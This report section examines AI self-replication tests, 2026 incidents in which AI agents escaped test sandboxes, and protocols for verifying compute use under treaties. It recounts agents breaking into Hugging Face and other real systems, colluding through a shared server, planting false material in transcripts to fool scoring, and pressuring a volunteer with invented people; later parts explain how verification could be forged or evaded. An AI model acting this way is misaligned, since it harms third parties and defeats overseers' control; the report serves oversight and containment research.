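A person or a state might steal a model's weights, but an AI agent might also copy its own weights to another machine and run them there. Barnett describes the full version of this ability as obtaining computing power, copying the weights to new servers and adapting to shutdown attempts, all without human help.

RepliBench, which AISI published in April 2025, separately tests the steps a model would need to replicate on its own: getting money and computing power, copying weights out of a protected system, installing them elsewhere, and keeping them running. Models at the time could do many of the individual tasks involved, including taking weights from systems with simple security, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. AISI judged that they did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own.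 At the end of that year, it reported in a review of trends that the success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to more than 50% in 2025.

AISI cautioned that these were simplified tests under controlled conditions and that the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. A model that completes each step in a separate exercise may still fail to complete them all in sequence, when one mistake can end the attempt and defenders are looking for intrusions. But this caution applied to 2025 models, and later ones are considerably better at long tasks. The probability of escape also depends on the particular company's security, so it can't be calculated from pass rates on separate steps.

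The limits discussed above would hinder an AI much as they hinder a human thief. Under a cap of 5 gigabytes a day, it would need weeks or months to move a frontier model's weights, and it would then need a server with at least eight data-centre chips that nobody was checking to run them. A small open-weight model has neither problem, since anyone can download its weights and run them on ordinary hardware, but it is less capable of surviving by itself.

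Barnett points out that some self-replicating systems might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm. For a dangerous one, he cites a RAND study of last resorts, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. He thinks even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded against the pulses.

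## What the containment failures of 2026 showed

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic and the UK's AISI soon disclosed incidents of their own. The agents were trying to complete hacking tests, and no incident reported so far is known to involve a model copying its own weights out. But the cases show how real sandboxes fail, who notices, and how quickly anyone can stop an escaped agent.

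### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. To see their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. To contain the agents, OpenAI ran each one in its own isolated container with no direct internet connection, according to its August 2026 technical report. The agents still needed standard software, so they could all reach an internal server that supplied it. That server could fetch files from outside, and the agents escaped through it.

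Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a version with more safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was an unreleased research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had left messages for one another on the software server, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Many had received an impossible task by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat.

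Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as correct answers. They didn't use the codes, because they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject any code obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the systems that process Hugging Face's datasets, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also got into OpenAI's own research systems and read 956 stored secrets there, including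 credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the software server, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the server, closed the holes they had found, and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

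Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert on 19 July, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

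OpenAI then shut down ExploitGym, removed the software server from the test environment and locked away the research model's weights. By 23 July its staff reported having stopped all work using that family of models, but on 29 July they found another version still in use. OpenAI had overlooked a running model for six days while searching its own systems in an emergency, so an outside inspector could easily overlook one too.

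The company also promised stronger sandboxes with two independent network barriers, and wider monitoring of what agents write as they reason. Under the new rules, staff who receive a serious alert must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### An open connection by mistake, and one on purpose

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The runs involved an environment provided by Irregular, a firm that helps developers test their models. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection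 was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials, got into a database with several hundred rows of real data, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it before the registry removed it about an hour later. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then took the date on the computers, 2026, as proof that the whole environment was staged. An internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

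Anthropic finds the last result encouraging because that model was the newest of the three, but cautions that three cases under different conditions are not a controlled comparison. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also mentions a temporary halt in training and organisational changes.

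AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. The agents did not have to escape, because testers had given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

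GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear to have no permitted solution, though agents misbehaved in other runs when the instructions were correct. AISI now expects its testers to justify any internet access they grant, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

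Models from Google DeepMind and Meta also caused breaches in 2026, according to *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, a Bloomberg report published by The Straits Times.

### The shutdown that failed

On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent got out of another sandbox during training. Its task was to identify a person from biographical clues, using a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and sent at least 20 questions to an outside chatbot.

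OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). A human reviewer acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

In two and a half hours, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry a file the size of Kimi K3 seven times. A cap of 5 gigabytes a day would let out about half a gigabyte in that time. Nothing suggests this agent had access to any weights, but a hardware egress limit would have kept working while the shutdown failed.

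OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe, had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. It had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt, which it did. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, the company gave up training that model. It also paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. This was OpenAI's second training pause of the year. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that its upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

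### Why the sandboxes failed

Anthropic's cases come closest to a simple configuration error. Someone could have found the open connection by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before the first run, and Anthropic lists this check among the precautions that it and Irregular should have taken.

OpenAI had blocked direct connections to the internet, but it permitted a connection to a server that could reach the internet. Such a server is safe only if it holds a fixed copy of the software, or if its own connections are as restricted as the agents'.

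Sharing that server also let hundreds of agents combine what they had found. Most of them accessed it with the same credentials. In Lampson's terms, the server was a storage channel. Later agents also benefited from earlier ones. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found keys that others had left behind and used them to regain administrator control. At AISI, an agent left public notes and working accounts for others attempting the same challenge, and some of those agents used them. Babcock and colleagues' requirements for test containers were meant to prevent both kinds of sharing.

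In nearly every case, the agent went outside its limits after the permitted approach failed. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks in July and a useless search tool in September. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude could not reach the fictional target. Checking that a test can be solved is therefore an easy safety measure, and AISI has added such checks. But it can't be the only one, because people will also give agents difficult or impossible tasks in ordinary work.

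Training may have made the problem worse at OpenAI. The company trained its research model during weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were both open. If agents that used them scored better, the training would have rewarded using them.

### Who noticed, and how late

| Incident | Who noticed first | Time before the tester noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | 11 days after agents got back onto the internet |
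| Anthropic's tests, from April | Anthropic, by rereading old transcripts | About three months for the earliest cases |
| AISI's tests, July | AISI's security team | Up to three days |
| OpenAI's training run, September | OpenAI's monitoring | 15 minutes |

In eleven days, at 5 gigabytes a day, a thief could steal about 55 gigabytes of weights, nearly all of a one-terabyte model compressed 16-fold. A daily cap has to be low enough that stealing the model would take longer than the company actually takes to notice. In July, noticing took much longer than the company's managers would probably have guessed.

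The victims did not reliably detect the incidents either. The two organisations that Anthropic reached first had noticed nothing. AISI's team contained its incident within about an hour of an alert from general security monitoring, but nobody had been watching the test itself.

A regulator that depended on public announcements would have learned about the Hugging Face incident on 16 July and about OpenAI's part in it five days later. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, a week after it started looking and three days after it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. OpenAI took five days to disclose the September escape.

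Other cases took longer to come out. In September OpenAI disclosed that its models had disrupted an Australian government website earlier in the year. It also confirmed that models in training and testing had accessed information on US government sites, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its agents had also used a German wiki to exchange thousands of messages, and Collins (2026) reports in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that the company kept this quiet for weeks. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* quotes the company as saying that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour when it isn't a conventional security breach. OpenAI said it was writing such a standard.

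California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company told investigators of more than 80 incidents but had made only 27 public. IBTimes UK notes that no court has tested the allegations and that the figure is not a count of successful attacks. Inc. Russia reports a further allegation that OpenAI privately notified dozens of organisations about intrusions by its agents. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says that every large developer faces these risks.

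### Reconstructing a breach from the logs

Investigators could reconstruct the July attack because both companies had kept records. OpenAI had the agents' messages and transcripts, and Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its own systems. The name of OpenAI's software server and an outside account that the agents had used appeared in both investigations, which helped confirm that the two investigations concerned the same attack. An inspector with access only to the developer would not have had Hugging Face's records.

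The transcripts were not entirely reliable. The agents expected the scoring program to read them and looked for ways to alter them. About 7 per cent of those that Wijk and colleagues assessed contained small amounts of false material, which is a practical reason to keep logs where agents cannot change them. The investigators also had some 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they left much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

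They also worked within limits that OpenAI set. They spent six days on its premises and looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July, leaving out the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from their report. The investigators acknowledge that while drafting it they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by their conclusions. A government inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

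METR believes a full investigation should also establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives METR and three other groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, is allowed to study only models and periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material.

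Good records also let a developer test its fixes. In a separate case, a long-running OpenAI model took actions its users did not want. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company replayed some of those situations with new safeguards, which caught far more of the actions than before.

### How far the cases can be generalised

Two of the disclosures include the total number of runs. Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one in 12. AISI's agents all had internet access and a hard task, and AISI counted attempts as well as successful break-ins. Some of its agents used what others had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Neither figure is a general probability of escape, and nobody knows how many uneventful runs took place across the industry.

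Disclosure also depends on whether companies look for failures. Anthropic found its cases only because it reread old transcripts, and a company that never did so could honestly report none. After the first two announcements, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. The later cases make a pattern more likely, but they still come from a few organisations that chose to publish or that others exposed.

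The testers had also lowered some safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the protections on their public products would have detected or blocked the behaviour. This is plausible and gives a reason not to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary chatbot. It is less reassuring about research inside the laboratories, which OpenAI says often runs without those protections. The models used in that research are often the newest, so they would particularly interest a regulator concerned with containment.

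### Ordinary mistakes or more capable agents

Much of what went wrong looks like ordinary bad engineering. Staff shared credentials, left a connection open and let a test continue after an alert. Anthropic describes its own cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, which relays a Reuters investigation, OpenAI's researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security review. One source told Reuters that the company moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. If bad engineering is the right explanation, competent engineers with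 enough time could prevent most such failures.

The other reading is that the agents are becoming too capable for the usual kind of isolation. OpenAI's agents found flaws in the software server that its makers did not know about. After responders repaired it, the agents found another way out after about a day of renewed testing. AISI says it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. In several of AISI's cases, only an alert person prevented harm.

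Both readings are partly right. The mistakes were ordinary, but the agents found them unusually quickly. Security teams have always made mistakes, and they often had time to fix them before an attacker found them. Hundreds of persistent agents inside the network shorten that time to days or hours, so teams can no longer safely be as careless as they could in 2024.

None of these tests ran on an air-gapped network, so they provide no evidence about whether the strictest designs, such as the draft SL5 standard, would work. But they are evidence against sandboxes that depend on a single filter or trusted server. A hacking test on a simulated network should be among the easiest to isolate, because the developer can load all the software beforehand and disconnect the cable. An agent that does research on the live web needs a connection, so its developer has to rely on filters, monitoring and a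 shutdown that works.

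## Protocols for checking what declared chips are doing

A verifier checking declared chips has to work out what thousands of them have computed in someone else's data centre, perhaps against the owner's wishes, without learning the owner's trade secrets. Visiting the data centre would reveal little, because training a permitted model and training a forbidden one can use the same machines and differ only in code and data. In most proposals, therefore, the owner declares what the chips did and the verifier checks random parts of the declaration.

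### Shavit's protocol

Much of the later work builds on a protocol that Shavit (2023) set out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model of 2022. It assumes a prover who would gladly break the rule but only if it could still appear to comply. The protocol works as follows:

1. At random moments, the firmware on each chip briefly halts the work and copies the part of the model's weights that the chip holds in memory. In Shavit's example this happens about once every ten days.
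2. The prover keeps the copy. The verifier gets only a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice no other data would produce.
3. The prover also saves a training transcript, which contains the settings, the random seed, the training data in order and full copies of the weights at regular intervals. The verifier receives hashes of these too, so the prover cannot change them later.
4. The verifier chooses chips at random. Inspectors examine them on site or at a neutral location, check the serial numbers, read the logged hashes and look for signs of tampering.
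5. A cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the next stretch of training and compares the result with the next saved set. It repeats only a sample of stretches, since repeating them all would take as much computing as the original run.
6. If the transcript holds up, the same cluster checks whether the run obeyed the rule. It might add up the total compute, search the data for forbidden material or test the finished model. Only the verdict comes out.

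A secret training run would leave snapshots on the chips that don't match any declared transcript. The prover could forge a transcript to account for them, and step 5 is supposed to expose the forgery. But repeating the same training honestly gives slightly different results because of rounding, so the comparison has to accept small differences, which a forger can exploit.

Researchers have already fooled an earlier version of this test, which was meant to settle who owns a model. A state hiding a forbidden run would try harder, and might use more computing on the forgery than on the run itself. Shavit suggests several ways to make forgery harder. The verifier could require the prover to start every run from random numbers generated from a short seed, so that the prover can't pass off one long run as several short ones. It could also require the prover to commit to its data before training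 begins, when the prover can't yet know which weights the chips will log. Finally, the verifier could keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does.

Committing to the data in advance does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task, which do not exist before training starts. Shavit left a provably secure version of the protocol as an open problem. Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed testing for forged code and data as an unsolved problem.

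Chips that do other work, such as climate modelling, are also a problem for the protocol because nobody can reliably recognise such work automatically. Shavit would exempt some chips for now, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that the prover lets the verifier monitor.

### How many checks are enough

If a share f of the declared segments is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the probability of hitting at least one false segment is

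P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a fraction f of segments is false, each check misses with probability 1 − f, and cheating goes undetected only if all n checks miss. With 1 per cent of segments false, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 0.1 per cent false, that chance falls to 26 per cent, and the verifier needs about 3,000 checks to bring it back to 95 per cent.

These figures come from *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in June 2026. Cankaya points out that the number of checks depends on the share of segments that are false, not on the total amount of computing. This is correct if the share is fixed, but a treaty would more likely set its limit as an amount of computing. A million H100-equivalents at 40 per cent use perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸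 FLOP in a year, so a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be less than 0.1 per cent of the total. Catching it with 95 per cent probability would take about 3,800 checks. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 38,000, which is still a modest number for an automated system.

The quality of each check matters more. The formula assumes that a check always recognises a false segment. If 1 per cent of segments are false and a good forgery passes half the time, 300 checks have only a 78 per cent chance of catching the prover. Checks can also raise false alarms. If one honest segment in a thousand fails because of a technical fault, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a warning against treating an ambiguous technical sign as proof, and wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of steps for finding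 the cause.

Physical inspections take longer than automated checks, so the number of inspections is a tighter constraint. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden training run within a month of its end. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would require about 770 inspections a year, while catching one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would require about 24,000. The 90 per cent figure applies to runs that reach twice the permitted size, because snapshots saved before a run passes the limit are not evidence of a violation. Checking ten million faster chips worldwide for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232 inspectors if each examined 1,000 chips a year, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

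### Work left out of the declaration

A verifier may confirm every declared job and still miss one that the owner never declared. The verifier can look for such omissions through compute accounting, which compares the work the chips could have done with the work the owner reported.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and running at 40 per cent of capacity, performs about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. If the verifier can account for only 90 per cent of this, the remaining 10 per cent could conceal a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest level at which any of the draft agreements would ban training. Over ten months, the same gap could conceal 10²⁵ FLOP. On a site ten times as large, a gap of 1 per cent could conceal the same amount of training over the same period.

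An owner can easily create such a gap by understating how efficiently its code ran. Suppose the chips reach 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, but the owner claims that inefficient code held the declared job to 36 per cent. A tenth of the work the chips did is then unaccounted for. To challenge the claim, the verifier must know how fast that job could have run on that cluster. Baker and colleagues list this estimate as an open research problem. Honest owners also lose time to faults and idle periods, so some discrepancy will always remain.

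The verifier can also look for physical evidence. If chips are doing undeclared work, the declared work will seem slower than necessary, or the chips will use more electricity than the declared work needs or use it in a pattern that doesn't fit that work. Sensors outside the chips can measure these signs without reading any data. Putting a sensor on every chip would give the smallest errors but could mean installing millions of devices. Using one sensor per rack would cost less but make it harder to see what individual chips are doing.

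In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe the final argument as a process of elimination, in which a data centre shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. They warn that this is hard to show with most available methods. Baker and colleagues think monitoring from outside the chip suits situations where a fairly small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable. Such situations will become rarer as better AI methods reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model.

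### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, drew on 18 expert interviews to combine these and other methods. They divide the verifier's work into four tasks: confirming that declarations are accurate, that the declared work obeys the rules, that known clusters aren't running undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden clusters. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle do all four tasks alone.

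| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The most direct view of the code and data a chip uses | The owner or supplier may have tampered with the chip | Versions exist but are probably breakable |
| Network taps | A record of data passing between machines, from separate devices | The fullest version needs redesigned hardware next to the chips | Devices and analysis still need development |
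| Analogue sensors | Evidence of total work from power, heat or emissions | Imprecise, and needs trusted clusters to repeat declared work | Several technical problems unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know what happened | A small, loyal team may stay silent | Ready with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies that reveal a lie | Some people lie well | Ready with little preparation |
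| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the prover's cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check it | In use for other treaties |

Several layers of verification protect better than one because each has to be evaded in a different way. Tampering with chips takes engineers, and any of them might report it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A programme could let employees see part of what their employer had declared and give them regular private meetings with the verifier, so that a government could not easily stop them from speaking. A violator would respond by relying on a few carefully vetted people, which will become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

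The layers do not help against a violation that all of them miss. A prover will exploit whichever of the four tasks the verifier does worst, so three good ways of checking declarations do not make up for a poor search for hidden sites.

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until substantial further research is done. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the mechanisms in their catalogue needed years of development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, is somewhat more hopeful, judging that checking rules on AI in data centres could be possible "within a few years" of serious effort. Both estimates count only from when governments commit themselves, and the Oxford one also depends on new monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified.

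### Telling training from inference

A treaty might allow a data centre to run AI models for customers (inference) but not to train them. The two activities usually look different from outside. In training, thousands of chips work in step and exchange large updates after each round, so their power use and network traffic rise and fall together. In inference, small groups of chips work independently, and their load follows customer demand.

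Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, who gave Anthropic's model Claude recordings of chips' power, memory use, clock speed and temperature. Claude judged whether the chips had been training or running a model, and how large the model was. Such a demonstration is useful for finding sites that deserve a closer look, but it is weak evidence about a state that knows the test and can add pointless calculations to smooth out the pattern. Scher and Thiergart expect classification from power use alone to be difficult against such an opponent. Temporary access to the owner's code would help, because the verifier could then record labelled examples of each activity.

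They think it more promising to make training impractical by restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside the group but only a slow link to the outside, enough for text but not for the updates that large-scale training needs. The restriction requires physical access and only small changes to existing technology, and the verifier never sees any code.

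A rough calculation shows how strong the restriction can be. Suppose the group produces 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each. One full set of updates for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, is two terabytes. Sending it over a link just large enough for the text would take about 58 days, and an ordinary training run exchanges updates many thousands of times.

Distributed training methods weaken this limit by letting each group train separately for long periods and then exchange compressed updates. If these methods cut the traffic per exchange a hundredfold, each exchange would take 14 hours instead of 58 days, and groups that need to exchange only once a day could train together. Scher and Thiergart also worry that several clusters of some 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together, so a verifier might have to monitor fairly small data centres.

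Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference. Much of the computing is inference, in which a model attempts tasks, and a separate step then adjusts the weights based on the results. A prover could collect the attempts on declared inference clusters and adjust the weights elsewhere. It would have to send the new weights back to the clusters, so the verifier has to limit incoming data as well. That is difficult for a service that accepts video, because customers need a fast incoming link and the prover could hide small weight updates in the traffic.

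For these reasons Baker and colleagues treat workload classification as a supplement. Even a perfect classifier would not reveal whether a permitted inference service was running a forbidden model.

### Chips that limit their own use

Some designers want hardware that prevents violations as well as recording them. Under flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, each AI chip would share an enclosure with a secure processor, and the enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips it may exchange data with. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years, then added to existing chips. Funding has been small for such a project, at $4.1 million in grants in 2024, according to Baker and colleagues.

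Offline licensing is a simpler control. The chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a new licence, which is a message that the licensing authority has signed with a secret key. The chip can check the signature itself, so it doesn't need a permanent internet connection. The authority renews the licence only while the owner's records show that the owner is following the rules. Chips smuggled to a secret site would soon slow down or stop, even if nobody found them.

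The lock works only on chips built or fitted with it, and a thief who stole the signing key could keep every such chip running. A treaty lock would also face far more capable opponents than the cryptocurrency miners Nvidia tried to restrict in 2021. The company used firmware to limit mining on one of its graphics cards, and one of its own drivers accidentally removed the limit.

A licence also lets its issuer shut down another country's AI industry during an unrelated dispute, which no government would lightly accept. Baker and colleagues mention two compromises. Any shutdown could require several parties' approval, or a small set of the owner's own chips could issue the licences while the verifier watched. In the second case, the verifier would know how many chips were running but could not switch them off. I find this easier to imagine between rivals, because the verifier keeps most of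 the information but gives up the power the other side would fear.

### Equipment for existing data centres

Designs that need new chips would take years to reach most data centres. Cankaya therefore set out to design a system from parts that already exist, for installation within weeks or months of an agreement. It should cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1 per cent. The design treats the AI chips as untrustworthy and watches the cables instead:

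1. Guards, cameras and inspectors make sure that a group of perhaps a few hundred chips can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables.
2. A tap on each cable reads a copy of all the traffic and sends the verifier only hashes of it. The tap has fixed circuits and no software that an attacker could change. The owner keeps the original traffic and recalculates the hashes, to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
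3. At any later time, the verifier can pick some of the hashes at random. The owner must then supply the matching traffic, together with the model and settings that produced it, to an isolated room inside its own data centre.
4. Separate computers in that room repeat the work. The owner trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last.
5. The computers compare their results with one another and with the recorded traffic, and check whether the work was permitted. A short verdict in an agreed format leaves the room, and both sides see exactly what it contains.

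The owner fails the check if it cannot supply traffic that matches a hash. If repeating the work gives a different result, someone has to find out whether a fault caused the difference or the owner lied.

The only parts that both sides have to trust are simple enough to inspect. One is an optical splitter, which splits the light from one cable into two so that each side can see whatever the other side's machines send. It is made by fusing glass fibres, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

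In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's outside links would add less than 0.01 per cent to its cost. Internal links between machines carry far more data and are harder to tap, so the system is better suited to monitoring inference than training. Monitoring a training run would require either a secure boundary around the entire cluster or taps on its fastest internal links.

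*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the tap in more detail. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a separate design that limits how much of the results of secret work could leave in the traffic. It uses the same principle as Rinberg and colleagues' checks for stolen weights.

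Taps capture only what passes through the cables. A prover might signal through radio emissions or the power supply, as Lampson's work on covert channels suggests. Cankaya aims to use filters and jamming to keep such leaks below the range of kilobits a second, because stopping them completely is much harder. A channel of one kilobit a second is far too slow to move a frontier model's weights, but it could carry about 11 megabytes of text a day, or ten pages for each of 360 people. That is too little to secretly serve a model to the public, but it could be enough for a weapons laboratory that wanted answers from a forbidden model.

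### Repeating a computation exactly

Every design that repeats declared work has to account for rounding. Computers round each intermediate result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and in a language model a tiny difference sometimes changes the next token. A verifier that insists on exact matches will therefore accuse honest owners of cheating, but accepting approximate matches lets a cheat hide data in the differences.

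*Verde* (2025) describes a way to settle disputes over the result of a long calculation, provided that results are reproducible. When two computers get different results, they first find the single step where the results diverge, and then the single operation within that step. A referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. Verde fixes the order of the calculations and uses higher-precision numbers so that machines doing the calculation correctly get the same result. According to Cankaya, this gave identical results on several types of Nvidia chip.

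Imposing a fixed order could slow the owner's work, so Cankaya proposes recording the original order instead. The verifier would need to know the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests were processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number. With such a record, Cankaya's simulation reproduced the rounding of a small open model, Qwen3 4B.

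This removes much of the excuse for inexact matches, at least for inference on a small model. However, the simulation may be slow. It is an early, unoptimised version, and an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed thought that emulating AI chips could take 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation. Random sampling makes computationally heavy checks practical, but only up to a limit.

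Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the isolated room. They prove mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret data in it. Cankaya cites a test in which one graphics processor took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 100 processors could check about 11,000 requests a day from a fleet of 200,000. If every check in a day passed, that would show with 95 per cent confidence that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules. Such a fleet might answer 17 billion requests a day, so nearly five million of them could still be forbidden. Current proofs also use whole numbers and do not exactly reproduce an AI chip's rounding.

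Prototypes so far test separate parts of these protocols. In a pilot by Britain's AISI with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, existing security features on chips kept safety tests confidential. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun testing memory wipes, which fill a machine's memory with random data so it cannot keep an undeclared model. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and wiping its disks would take hours.

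An open-source project, *Fides*, provides a software version of a tap for testing. Its documentation also relays Amodo's progress report on the network-tap approach. Of 17 engineering tasks, Amodo rated four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track. A government could buy many of the components today, but not a complete system.

### Trade secrets, tampering and back doors

AI companies object to inspections because the records that prove compliance contain their weights, data and methods, which a rival would want. The usual answer is to give the verifier only hashes and short verdicts and keep everything else in the owner's building. The verdicts contain far too little data for anyone to steal a model from them.

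They could still give away an encryption key. A verifier's computer might also report a deliberate fault to signal a particular bit, so Cankaya would cap the number of faults allowed before an investigation. Human inspectors are harder to limit because they remember what they see. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors, if they become reliable enough, might do open-ended inspections and have their memories wiped afterwards.

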